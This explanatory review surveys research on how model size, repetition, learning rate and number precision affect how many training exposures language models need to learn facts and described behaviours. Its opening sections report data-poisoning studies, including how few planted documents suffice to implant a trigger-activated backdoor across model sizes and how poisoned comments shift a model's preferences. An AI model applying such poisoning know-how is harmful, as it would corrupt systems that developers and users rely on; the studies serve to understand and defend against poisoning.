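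The researchers trained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data and trained each combination of model size and document count three times. They counted the association as learned if the trigger made the model's output much less predictable. Models of all four sizes learned it from 250 documents but not from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model.

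Only three counts were tested, so the threshold could still differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5. But the tests would have revealed a drop as steep as the one for exact text. In Xu and colleagues' book experiments, the threshold fell about fourfold between 1B and 8B. At that rate, the 13B model would have needed about an eighth as many documents as the 600M model, and 100 would have been more than enough. The course of training also suggests a constant count, because with 500 documents, models of all sizes learned the association after training on similar numbers of them.

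### Does extra training text cancel the advantage of size?

The 13B model trained on about 22 times as much text as the 600M model. The average gap between planted documents therefore grew from about 50 million tokens to about 1 billion, which left more time for forgetting. Perhaps the larger model learned more from each document but also forgot more between them.

The OLMo results suggest that this effect could be large enough for facts. If exposures were spread evenly over a run with 20 tokens per parameter, the lines fitted to the two OLMo models imply that by the end the 1B model would retain on average about 16% of the gain from each exposure, and the 7B model about 7%. On these rough figures, the 7B model would need to gain about twice as much per exposure to match the 1B model. If the 7B model had trained on only as much text as the 1B model, it would retain about 28%.

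But Souly and colleagues also trained their 600M and 2B models on half and on double the standard amount of text, and a given number of planted documents had a similar effect whatever the amount. The line for OLMo 1B implies that the effect should have differed a lot, since a run of 80 billion tokens should preserve less than a third as much of each gain as a run of 20 billion.

Their smaller experiments gave similar results. They resumed training a 6.9B Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended almost entirely on the number of planted examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the number of updates matters as well as the number of examples. The model also needed about the same number of batches with planted examples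 whether they came early or late in pretraining, which agrees with the OLMo result that more pretraining does not raise the gain.

In fine-tuning, the researchers did find that extra data slightly raised the number of planted examples needed. According to the formula they fitted for an 8B Llama model, a 50% success rate takes about 17 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 examples and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000.

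Extra text is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the count stayed constant. If adding training text at a fixed model size changes little, and adding text and parameters together also changes little, then size itself probably matters little for this association. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the comparisons at fixed size covered only a fourfold range of text and used models no larger than 2B parameters. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may be somewhat easier to poison and that the extra clean text may offset this. They cite fine-tuning experiments by Bowen and colleagues (2024) in which larger models were more susceptible.

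Developers often train larger models at lower learning rates, as OLMo's developers did, and this could also offset an advantage of size. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of planted examples needed from 90 to 20.

A trigger association also differs from most facts in ways that probably make it less sensitive to model size and spacing. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so ordinary text does little to overwrite what the model learns about it. All 250 documents are examples of the same simple rule, which even a small model can represent, but to learn a fact about one person, a model has to keep it distinct from similar facts about thousands of others. Souly and colleagues note that more complex behaviors may require different amounts of data.

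Spacing matters for some other kinds of text. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had a weaker effect in a corpus five times as large. Their longest run gave the 1B model about 22 times the standard amount of text for its size, whereas Souly and colleagues never went beyond double. Forgetting may matter less in short runs. Trigger associations also fade once the planted examples stop. The German-switching behavior weakened roughly with the logarithm of further training, much as the OLMo models' recall of invented facts did.

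The number of mentions a fact needs also depends on what else is in the data. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models, typically with 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people. The models first learned which answers were common overall, then stopped improving for a while before they began to link individual people to their facts. With ten times as many people, each person appeared a tenth as often, but this plateau lasted only about 6.5 times as long, so the models needed about a third fewer exposures per person before recall began.

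This is probably because biographies of other people help the model learn the general skill of looking up a fact by a person's name. The plateau disappeared when the researchers gave an untrained model the attention patterns of a trained one, which determine which earlier words a model draws on at each step. The plateau also became shorter when some people appeared much more often than others.

Two more recent studies of planted text fixed its share of the corpus instead of the number of documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted public comments favoring one of two rival names. When the comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a 65M model chose the favored name 74% of the time, up from 55%. The shift was about as large in models of up to 1.3B. Assuming the larger models trained on at least as much text, their training data contained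 at least as many planted comments, so they showed no sign of learning the preference from fewer. Fine-tuning on example conversations then removed more of the shift in the larger models. The 65M model kept about 40% of it, while the 709M and 1.3B models kept less than 15%.

The other study, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), measured general damage rather than the learning of a particular association. Corrupting a share *ε* of the training tokens caused a relative loss of quality on clean text of about *Cε*^*a*. Both *C* and *a* increased with model size. A higher *C* means more damage, but a higher *a* makes the damage shrink faster as *ε* falls. Larger models could therefore be more sensitive to heavy corruption and less sensitive to the tiny shares that Souly and colleagues tested.

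## Why does size help, and can a smaller model catch up through repetition?

Larger models appear to need fewer exposures mainly because each exposure changes them more. Lack of storage space explains little of the difference, except in small models trained on very large amounts of text or numbers of facts. Forgetting also contributes, most clearly in very small models. In a large 2026 experiment on web search, extra repetition let a small model catch up with one 23 times its size on the exact questions both had trained on, but it made the small model worse at new questions about the same material.

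### How much can a model store?

A network with a fixed number of parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this limit in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A birth date picked at random from 67,200 possible dates takes about 16 bits (log₂ 67,200), and a birth city picked from 200 takes 7.6 bits. The five independent facts in each of their invented biographies total about 47 bits.

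"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" reports experiments that trained GPT-2-style models of up to several hundred million parameters on as many as 20 million biographies. The models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and at most about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the facts about roughly four million people.

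These two figures imply that a larger model can learn the same facts from fewer exposures. To store 100 million bits of facts, a 50M-parameter model would need 1,000 exposures per fact, while a 100M-parameter model would need about 100. When the facts nearly fill a model's capacity, doubling its size could therefore cut the exposures needed by about 90%.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, estimated a higher limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on random sequences until the models could store no more. A random sequence has no pattern, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. The figure is a limit on raw storage, and a model may not be able to answer questions about what it has stored.

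Most facts fall far below these limits because few appear 1,000 times and other text interferes with learning them. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk text, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored somewhat less than models that had seen each fact 100 times with no junk. Adding a special token to the start of every useful text reduced the drop at 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold.

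Estimates of capacity can also depend on how long the researchers trained the model. Lu and colleagues (2024) calculated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize Wikidata, a public database of facts. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) points out that they based this estimate on runs of 50 to 200 epochs, although their own tests showed recall still improving up to 1,000 epochs.

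Small models do run out of storage if they train for long enough. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a 6M-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 tokens per parameter, then taught it Spanish while penalizing any change in its earlier predictions. The model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model that had trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without losing English. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same loss (average prediction error) in pretraining. The storage limit matters in practice because developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

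### An experiment that separates size from repetition

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether repetition can make up for size. In *Octen-WebGR*, they trained language models to work as a search engine. Given a query such as "nyt connections", the model must produce the identifier of the page that most users click on, here a New York Times puzzle. Each identifier has two tokens, each with 65,536 possible values. The first stands for a group of similar pages, and the second picks out one page in that group.

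An exposure in this experiment is one training example that pairs a given query with a given page. The task is narrower than learning from prose. The model learns to predict only the two identifier tokens, whereas an ordinary document also trains it on grammar, style and everything else in the text. It sees only other query–page pairs between exposures, and it can choose only identifiers that exist. Testing it on a training query is much like testing verbatim recall, while testing it on a new query for the same page is closer to testing fact recall. The results are therefore better evidence about how size and repetition trade off than about how many exposures a model would need to learn a fact from a news article.

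The researchers compared five open models of the Qwen3 family, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, on sets of 2, 8 and 32 million pages. Every model first learned the task on a separate set of pages. It then trained on two queries for each new page and saw each query twice.

On 8 million pages, the two exposures raised the log probability of the right identifier by 1.52 nats at 0.6B, 2.02 at 1.7B, 3.72 at 4B, 4.62 at 8B and 5.45 at 14B. This made the right identifier about 4.6 times as likely as before for the smallest model (*e*^1.52) and about 233 times as likely for the largest (*e*^5.45). After training, the 0.6B model ranked the right page first for 31.1% of the trained queries, and the 14B model did so for 87.5%.

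The models had plenty of storage left. On 32 million pages, the 0.6B model stored 0.19 bits per parameter and the 14B model only 0.03. Even the finished 4B search engine, which covers 201 million pages, stored only about 0.66. Among pairs followed by the same amount of training, the gain on the first identifier token was no smaller with 32 million pages than with 8 million, whereas a shortage of space should have made it smaller.

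The learning rate, which was the same for all five models, may be a confounder. Training moves each parameter by a similar amount whatever the model's size. A larger model has more parameters moving together, so its output probably shifts further. Part of its larger gain could therefore come from an effectively higher learning rate, and tuning the rate separately for each size might narrow the gap.

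### Sixteen exposures against 23 times the parameters

Xu, Zhang and colleagues next gave the 0.6B model up to 16 exposures to each pair on the set of 32 million pages. The table shows how often the models ranked the right page first for trained queries and for 4,000 queries kept out of training.

| Model | Exposures per pair | Gain in nats | Trained queries | Unseen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
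| 0.6B | 0 | – | 12.6% | 13.7% |
| 0.6B | 2 | 1.50 | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 0.6B | 4 | 2.27 | 26.2% | 18.4% |
| 0.6B | 8 | 3.63 | 41.1% | 17.2% |
| 0.6B | 16 | 5.39 | 67.4% | 14.5% |
| 14B | 0 | – | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| 14B | 2 | 5.26 | 64.3% | 22.1% |

On trained queries, the small model with 16 exposures did slightly better than the 14B model with two, so eight times as many exposures made up for a 23-fold difference in size. Its run needed about a quarter of the computation, though both runs took 14.4 hours on the same number of chips.

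On unseen queries, the small model did no better after four exposures than after two, within the margin of error, and then got worse. After 16 exposures, it had lost most of its gain from the first two. It had apparently fitted the two queries it saw for each page more and more closely, at the expense of other ways of asking for the same page. The 14B model started lower than the small one on unseen queries but ended well above it.

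To check whether the problem was repetition itself, the researchers trained the 0.6B model on 16 examples for each of the 3.8 million pages that had at least 16 known queries. One run used two queries per page, repeated eight times each, and the other used 16 different queries once each. Before training, the model ranked the right page first for 12.0% of unseen queries. This rose to 18.6% after the repeated examples and 30.6% after the varied ones.

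Most of the improvement was on queries that resembled one of the 16 training queries, but accuracy on the others also rose from 6.8% to 14.0%. The improvement came with weaker memorization of individual queries. The model answered the two repeated queries correctly 79.3% of the time when it was trained on each eight times, and 24.5% of the time when it was trained on each once.

Repetition can therefore make up for a model's smaller size when the model only has to correctly answer prompts it has trained on, but identical repetition was not enough for new prompts. Varied exposures might be enough, although the researchers did not train the larger models on the same 16 queries per page, so there is no direct comparison.

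A small model can also catch up by covering fewer pages. The company's finished 0.6B search engine covers only 31 million pages, mostly homepages and popular pages, so each gets more exposures for a given amount of training. When the right page is among them, the 0.6B model ranks it first 81.9% of the time, almost the same as the 4B model's 82.3%.

The click data belong to Octen, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments exactly. Each result also comes from a single training run, though repeating one run with the examples in a different order changed its accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, much less than the main differences. A more serious limitation is that only the 0.6B model trained with more than two exposures per pair, so we can't tell from these results how quickly the benefit of repetition levels off in larger models.

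### Do larger models forget less?

In the search experiment, larger models did not forget a smaller share of what they learned. In the runs on 32 million pages, pairs first seen early in training kept 20% to 29% less of their gain on the first identifier token than pairs first seen late. When the researchers varied the batch size, the 0.6B models kept 67% to 72% of their gain after a given amount of later training, and the 4B models kept 65% to 66%. Chang and colleagues' 1B and 7B models also forgot at similar rates. Some studies may find that larger models forget less partly because those models gain more to begin with.

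Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found a clearer difference among smaller models. They attribute it to interference between different kinds of text, which share the same parameters. An update on common text can undo what the model has just learned from rare text. A small network needs most of its parameters for common patterns and keeps adjusting those parameters. A larger one can learn the common patterns well enough that they cause only weak updates, which leave the rare patterns intact.

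They worked this out mathematically for a simple network that learns several tasks at once. Each task depends on a set of features, and the value of learning a feature is

utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature matters for the task

A network with room for *N* features ends up with the *N* most useful ones. It keeps a rare feature only if that feature is more useful than the least useful common feature it would otherwise keep. Suppose the utility of the *N*th most useful common feature falls as 1/*N*². A task that appears a quarter as often then needs a network twice as wide. If the network is too narrow, it learns a little each time the rare task appears and forgets it before the next time.

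According to this account, a small model can't catch up on a rare task by training longer on the same mixture of text, because the task remains just as rare. Increasing the task's share of the mixture would help, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be a more efficient way to teach it than training a larger model.

To test the idea in language models, they trained OLMo models of 4M to 4B parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with examples of two artificial tasks mixed in. In one task, the model had to work out a hidden order among 100 arbitrary tokens from 5,000 example pairs, then compare pairs it had not seen. The examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

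Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples, and they did better on both trained and new pairs. Models learned less when the same number of examples came in bunches with longer gaps between them. In the 20M model, the parameter changes caused by ordinary text often overlapped with those needed for the comparison task, but there was almost no overlap in the 1B model.

These findings are compatible with the web search findings if interference mainly affects models that are very small for the amount of text they learn from. The smallest search model had 600 million parameters, 30 times as many as the model in which Huang and colleagues measured the strongest interference. They did not test models with more than 4 billion parameters or models trained for unusually long.

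### Does a larger model already know more?

The larger model did not start with an advantage in the search experiment. Before any training on the set of 8 million pages, the 0.6B model ranked the right page first for 18.4% of the queries and the 14B model for 16.3%. This rules out the simplest version of another possible explanation, that larger models learn faster because they already know more about the subject.

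Background knowledge could still make each exposure more effective. A model that already knows what a website offers might need to see only its address paired with the identifier to work out which queries should lead there. If so, larger models should benefit more from such training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained models on some pages using only the address, and the larger model had no advantage. Two exposures raised the log probability of the right answer to a real query by 0.37 nats at 0.6B and 0.35 at 4B. When the models trained on a page's queries instead, two exposures to each query raised it by 1.59 nats at 0.6B and 3.93 at 4B.

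Related training, however, clearly helped. After one exposure to a query, a 4B model ranked the right page first 44.2% of the time for pages that had long been in the index and 10.1% of the time for newly added ones. The older pages had a median of 98 training queries each, compared with two for the new ones. Among pages that had appeared equally often in training, the gap between old and new was only two to five percentage points. What looks like learning from one exposure can therefore depend on many earlier exposures to other questions with the same answer.

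This evidence is specific to matching queries with pages. Background knowledge could matter more for prose, where a model has to understand a passage before it can extract a fact. However, Chang and colleagues' tests with prose also showed no benefit from pretraining beyond an early stage.

### Can early training get in the way?

What a model learns first may make it harder to learn something else later. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, call this primacy bias. They trained small image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, then on pictures with mostly correct labels. Even after a long second phase, these networks were less accurate than networks of the same size that had trained on correct labels from the start. The gap was much smaller for larger networks and almost disappeared for the largest. The larger networks also relied less on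 the units that had responded most strongly during the first phase.

The evidence from language models is weaker. The researchers trained models of 100M, 500M and 1B parameters, starting with English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half of training, three quarters of the updates were on English in every run. At all three sizes, models that had started on something else ended up worse at predicting English than those that had started on English. Because the larger models trained on more text, these runs can't show whether size protects a model when the amount of text is the same.

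These results may not show primacy bias, because the models that started with English saw more than twice as much of it overall. Harwani and Zheng judged that each half of training was long enough for the models to learn nearly all they could. But the 1B model trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, far less than the usual 20 tokens per parameter, so it might have needed more English.

A proposed remedy called Exposure Therapy replaces some updates throughout training with updates on samples of the data that will come later. With 30% of updates replaced, the 1B models predicted English better, and their average performance on both kinds of text improved. The remedy would help whether the models needed more English or earlier English, since it provides both.

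### Learning rate and timing

The value of an exposure also depends on the learning rate when it happens and on how much training comes after it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting followed the sum of the learning rates after an exposure more closely than the number of updates:

Λ = *η*₍t+1₎ + *η*₍t+2₎ + … + *η*₍T₎

Here *η*₍s₎ is the learning rate at update *s*, *t* is the update that included the exposure, and *T* is the last update. In one training round of their 4B model, pairs were about half forgotten at Λ ≈ 0.42 and almost entirely forgotten above 0.56, judged by whether the right page was still among the model's top ten. At the highest learning rate in that round, 0.0001, a Λ of 0.42 takes 4,200 updates. When the rate is falling toward zero, the same amount of forgetting takes many more updates. In a later round, the model remembered pairs followed by 5,900 updates at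 declining rates as well as it remembered more recent ones.

A late exposure therefore has less time to fade, but the model learns little from it if the learning rate is already too low. The researchers trained two runs on the same examples in the same order with different learning rates, then compared pairs of exposures that had nearly the same Λ after them. Accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points when the exposure came at 79% of the peak rate, but only 0.3 points at 35%. At 20% or less, exposures added almost nothing. The researchers recommend placing important examples late in training, while the rate is still at least a quarter of its peak.

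The benefit of late placement was not consistent. In one round, the model correctly answered 45.3% of queries that came during the final decline in the learning rate and 30.0% of those that came earlier. In the next round, where the decline took up most of the training, there was no difference. The earlier round's gap also nearly disappeared when the researchers sampled queries by popularity, probably because the model had already seen popular queries many times.

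In fine-tuning, a lower learning rate protects old knowledge but requires more exposures to the new material. When Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to small English models, halving an already low rate doubled the number of updates needed to reach the same result and did little more to reduce forgetting. They could train quickly at a high rate without much forgetting if they mixed in text resembling the original training data, including text the model had generated.

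### Number precision

Developers can save computation by training with less precise numbers, but the model may then need more exposures to rare facts. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, compared standard 16-bit training with NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia. They trained small models on biographies of invented people who each appeared between 1 and 256 times. At several levels of recall from 20% to 80%, they calculated how many times as many exposures the 4-bit model needed as the 16-bit model, then averaged the ratios.

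40M models trained in 4-bit needed 1.32 times as many exposures as those trained in 16-bit when the data consisted only of biographies, and 1.52 times as many when the biographies were mixed into web text. When the researchers tested the 4-bit models using 16-bit calculations, the ratios fell to 1.26 and 1.30, so most of the extra exposures in the first case and more than half in the second came from training in 4-bit rather than from testing in it.

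The problem barely showed in average loss, the usual measure of training progress, which differed between the models by only 0.5% on biographies and 2% on web text. Most words in the biographies belonged either to standard sentences or to facts that both models had seen often enough to learn, and the web text used to measure loss contained none of the invented facts. Even at equal loss, the 4-bit model needed about 1.2 times as many exposures.

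Rounding to four bits adds noise to the gradient, which determines how training changes each parameter. Adam, a common training method, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. If the noise's average squared size is *r* times that of the ordinary gradient, this estimate grows by a factor of √(1 + *r*). Each exposure then changes the model less, and the number of exposures needed grows by the same factor. Noise as strong as the gradient would raise that number by about 41%.

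A higher learning rate could make up for the smaller steps, but it would also amplify the noise. When Lu and Zhang raised the rate to restore the average step size, 4-bit training still needed just as many extra exposures. In a test with artificial noise twice as strong as the rounding error, they attributed about two thirds of the extra exposures to each step's less accurate direction and the rest to its smaller size.

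The models tested had up to about 100 million parameters. At that size, the overhead at equal loss grew from 1.05 to 1.22 times as the amount of training and the number of facts both increased, so it could be higher or lower in large models trained on trillions of tokens. The questions were sentences from the training biographies with the answer cut off, so the figures measure something closer to verbatim recall than to fact recall.

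By contrast, rounding a model's parameters after training can remove facts it has already learned. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits did not reduce the knowledge stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

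## Do larger models get better at acting on what they have only read?

Larger models are probably better at acting on descriptions they have seen only in training, but the evidence is weaker than it is for recitation or recall. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 10% to 37% as model size grew from 400 million to 175 billion parameters. Part of that rise came from larger models being better at the tasks themselves. In a later experiment with a task that every model could do, performance rose only slightly with size. Small and large models both have trouble combining two facts learned from separate fine-tuning documents, although newer frontier models are much better at combining facts they know from pretraining.

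### Seven chatbots known only by description

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. Kakapo picks the name out of a tweet, Narwhal labels a fragment of a poem as positive or negative, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The training text described these tasks but never showed a chatbot carrying one out. To test a model, the researchers prompted it with a chatbot's name and a question, using 100 questions per chatbot, and averaged the share of correct responses over the seven. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored 2% before this training.

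In Experiment 1a, the researchers fine-tuned that model on 300 identical copies of each one-sentence description, for up to five epochs. It scored at most 6%, and did better after one epoch than after five. They attribute the small difference from 2% to noise in the automatic grading of one task. With eight documents per batch, five epochs meant roughly a thousand updates on each chatbot's description, so a shortage of exposures can't explain the failure.

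Experiment 1b used 300 rewordings of each description instead of copies. The rewordings were written by ChatGPT and included lines such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". After one epoch, the 175B model scored 17%. Rewording a tenth of the descriptions was enough to raise its score above the 2% baseline.

Some versions of the training data also included demonstrations, which are sample conversations with three extra chatbots that the researchers did not test, such as one that replies in French. Demonstrations could teach a model that a chatbot's description predicts its behavior. Adding 50 demonstrations for each extra chatbot raised the 175B model's score from 17% to 37%, but demonstrations without rewordings left it no better than the baseline.

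Experiment 1c added 200 documents per chatbot that linked its name to its aliases without mentioning its task. The prompt gave only an alias, such as "Latent's AI assistant", so the model had to combine information from two documents. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%. Most scores were close to zero on every task except Pangolin's, which was to answer in German. With one prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which the researchers argue is impossible without out-of-context reasoning.

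### How accuracy rose with size

The table shows each model's percentage accuracy in Experiment 1b after training on both rewordings and demonstrations. LLaMA is a family of models from Meta.

| Task | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase (Quokka) | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 76 | 98 |
| Opposites (Raccoon) | 0 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 51 | 31 |
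| Calling codes (Aardvark) | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive or negative (Narwhal) | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Finding names (Kakapo) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| German (Pangolin) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong answers (Albatross) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 22 | 23 |

Average accuracy among the GPT-3 models rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Nearly all of the gain came from three tasks: the fixed phrase, opposites and calling codes. Even the largest model scored zero on two other tasks. Berglund and colleagues report that accuracy also improved with size in LLaMA, but the gain averaged only about one percentage point, and the 13B model did worse than the 7B model at opposites.

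Scores also depended heavily on the wording of the test prompt. The 175B model scored between 19% and 42% on five prompts, and the 6.7B model's score on its best prompt matched the 175B model's score on one of the others. The prompt probably also caused the zeros for German, since GPT-3 managed the same task in the harder Experiment 1c. Still, accuracy rose with every step in size on all five prompts. There was no clear trend on two further prompts that began with a worked example from another chatbot, where no model exceeded 8%. The overall trend was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different set of tasks, chosen by an automatic procedure.

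The two families had very different numbers of exposures to each fact. The GPT-3 models used batches of eight documents and trained on each chatbot's task in a little over 200 updates. The LLaMA models used batches of 512 or 1,024 documents, so their whole training run took at most seven updates under the stated settings. Yet LLaMA-7B scored 22%, not far below the 29% scored by the GPT-3 model of similar size. The number of differently worded documents may therefore matter more for acting on a description than the number of updates that contain them, although the families also differed in learning rate and pretraining.

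Accuracy fell only modestly when Berglund and colleagues diluted the descriptions with ordinary web text until it made up 80% of the training data.

### Recalling a description is easier than acting on it

A model that fails to answer in German may be unable to recall what Pangolin does, or it may recall this but not act on it. To tell these apart, Berglund and colleagues asked models about the chatbots' tasks using 50 prompts absent from training, and searched the answers for the right keywords. When trained on enough rewordings of the descriptions, even the smallest models came close to the highest score the test allowed.

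More rewordings helped the small models much less with acting on a description than with recalling it. With enough data, a small model can reach the exposure threshold for recall, but it may have no threshold for action within the range tested, because its accuracy levels off far below any useful target. The larger models needed fewer rewordings for both, which is the most direct evidence from these experiments that size lowers the number of exposures needed to act on a description.

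### Are larger models only better at the tasks?

A model can't give Zimbabwe's calling code on Aardvark's behalf if it doesn't know the code. Small models are worse at such tasks even when the instruction is right there in the prompt, so some of the trend has nothing to do with learning from descriptions. We can write this as

accuracy from training = accuracy when told in the prompt × *r*

where *r* is the share of a model's ability that survives when it has met the instruction only in training. If *r* were the same at every size, greater skill at the tasks would explain the whole trend.

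Berglund and colleagues measured both accuracies for the GPT-3 models. To get base models to follow instructions, they started each prompt with a fixed set of examples of other instructions with correct responses. Models always did better when the information was in the prompt, and the gap widened between 6.7B and 175B. *r* followed no consistent pattern across sizes, although a constant *r* would also have widened the gap. The researchers call for less noisy experiments on much larger models.

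Quokka's task gives the cleanest comparison between model sizes because repeating a fixed phrase takes no knowledge or skill. The smallest model repeated the phrase 60% of the time, and the largest did so every time. But the phrase appears in the training text, so the task is close to a test of recall.

### When descriptions conflict with examples

In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) chose a task that models of every size could do, which was to begin a short profile of a teacher with "Male" or "Female". They fine-tuned models on 300 profiles in which, for instance, 20% of teachers from European countries were women. The training data also included statements that nearly all teachers in one European country are women, but no profiles from that country. For a teacher from that country, a model could therefore follow either the statements or the pattern in the other European profiles.

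They measured how far the statements shifted the model's choice:

effect = log odds of the stated gender with the statements in training − log odds without them

The odds are the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other, and the effect is measured in nats. The table shows the average effect in four versions of the experiment.

| Version | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
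|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and prompt both name the country | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Prompt names only the capital | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Statements name only cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Statements avoid the words "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

In the basic version, a more than 400-fold increase in size raised the effect by only 0.21 nats. An effect of 0.52 nats would move a probability of 20% to about 30%. A model that fully followed the statements would move it to about 90%, an effect of 3.6 nats. The 7B Llama 2 model responded to the statements almost three times as strongly as the 175B GPT-3 model, and more strongly than the 13B Llama 2 model, so something other than size mattered more. Training settings are one possible cause, since the researchers trained the Llama models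 themselves and the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's service.

Size seems to matter more in two of the harder versions. In one, the statements used words such as "women" instead of "female", so that a model couldn't succeed by associating a country's name with the answer word. The effect in GPT-3 then rose with model size, from almost nothing to 0.35 nats. It also rose with size when the prompt named only the capital, but it stayed flat when the statements named only cities.

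Much of the trend also disappeared when Meinke and Evans added accurate statements about countries whose profiles were in the training data, which gave the models evidence that such statements are reliable. With these statements added, the effect in the basic version ranged from 0.50 to 0.64 nats across the GPT-3 models and was nearly the same for the smallest model as for the largest. Small models may therefore be limited less by their ability to use the statements than by a lack of evidence that the statements are reliable.

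Meinke and Evans had expected from the chatbot experiments that larger models would rely more on descriptions, but they concluded there was no clear trend. The two results are compatible. Any model can write "Male" or "Female", so larger models could not score higher here just by being better at the task. The statements also had to compete with examples. If a larger model learns more from every exposure, it learns more from both the statements and the examples, and their effects partly cancel.

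Other evidence suggests that size has a real effect. Meinke and Evans cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who analyzed which training texts most influence a model's output, in models of up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models were influenced more by texts related in meaning to the prompt, while smaller models were influenced more by texts that only shared strings of words with it.

### Facts that no document states

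Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, set a harder problem, in which no training document stated what the model had to know. In one task, they fine-tuned models on the distances and directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337", which was Paris. Each of five such places appeared in about 5,000 training examples, and the model trained on each example once. GPT-3.5 then named the right city 56% of the time on average. In a multiple-choice test, it also had to pick a typical local food from five options, the others being foods from neighboring countries. It gave the right answer a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

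The researchers trained GPT-4 on the same data for this task and three others: estimating how biased a coin is, identifying which two arithmetic functions produced a set of numbers, and solving a logic puzzle. GPT-4 did better on all four, although the researchers had chosen the training settings to suit GPT-3.5. On every task except the one with cities, GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at predicting new examples of the kind it had trained on, but it was better at stating and using what those examples implied.

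GPT-3.5 also did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than after training on them. Skill at using examples in a prompt therefore can't explain its success here, though it might explain the chatbot results.

However, OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and the two may also differ in design and fine-tuning method. Treutlein and colleagues say their results suggest an improvement with scale but don't establish one. In their post about the work, they say they expect the ability to grow with model size, while a reply below it says two models are too few for firm conclusions.

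That discussion also suggests why larger models might do better. A pretrained model may already have an internal representation of Paris, or of the function "subtract 176", along with everything needed to talk about it. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect a new name to that representation. Larger models probably have more such representations. According to the reply, this could explain part of the results, but models learned to predict the training examples far more reliably than they learned to state the underlying fact.

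What a model learned in pretraining can also lead it to wrong answers. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even after training on distances to other cities in Turkey. The researchers attribute this to a strong bias toward well-known cities from pretraining.

The coin task shows a limit on what model size can do. Any learner needs at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. When the evidence for a fact is spread over many documents, a model of any size needs enough of them to make the conclusion likely.

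### Reversed statements

A model that learns a statement in one direction often can't use it in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on sentences such as "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014". This training did not make the model more likely to complete "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called" with his name. Even many exposures to a statement in one order may therefore not help a model answer a question that runs the other way. Berglund and colleagues suggest training on both orders.

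The GPT-3.5 models of Treutlein and colleagues avoided the problem in one case. Though trained only to predict a function's output from its input, they could also work out the input from the output. The researchers suggest that this worked because the functions were simple and the models had already learned how to invert them during pretraining. Two unfamiliar names are not linked by a rule that a model could have learned this way.

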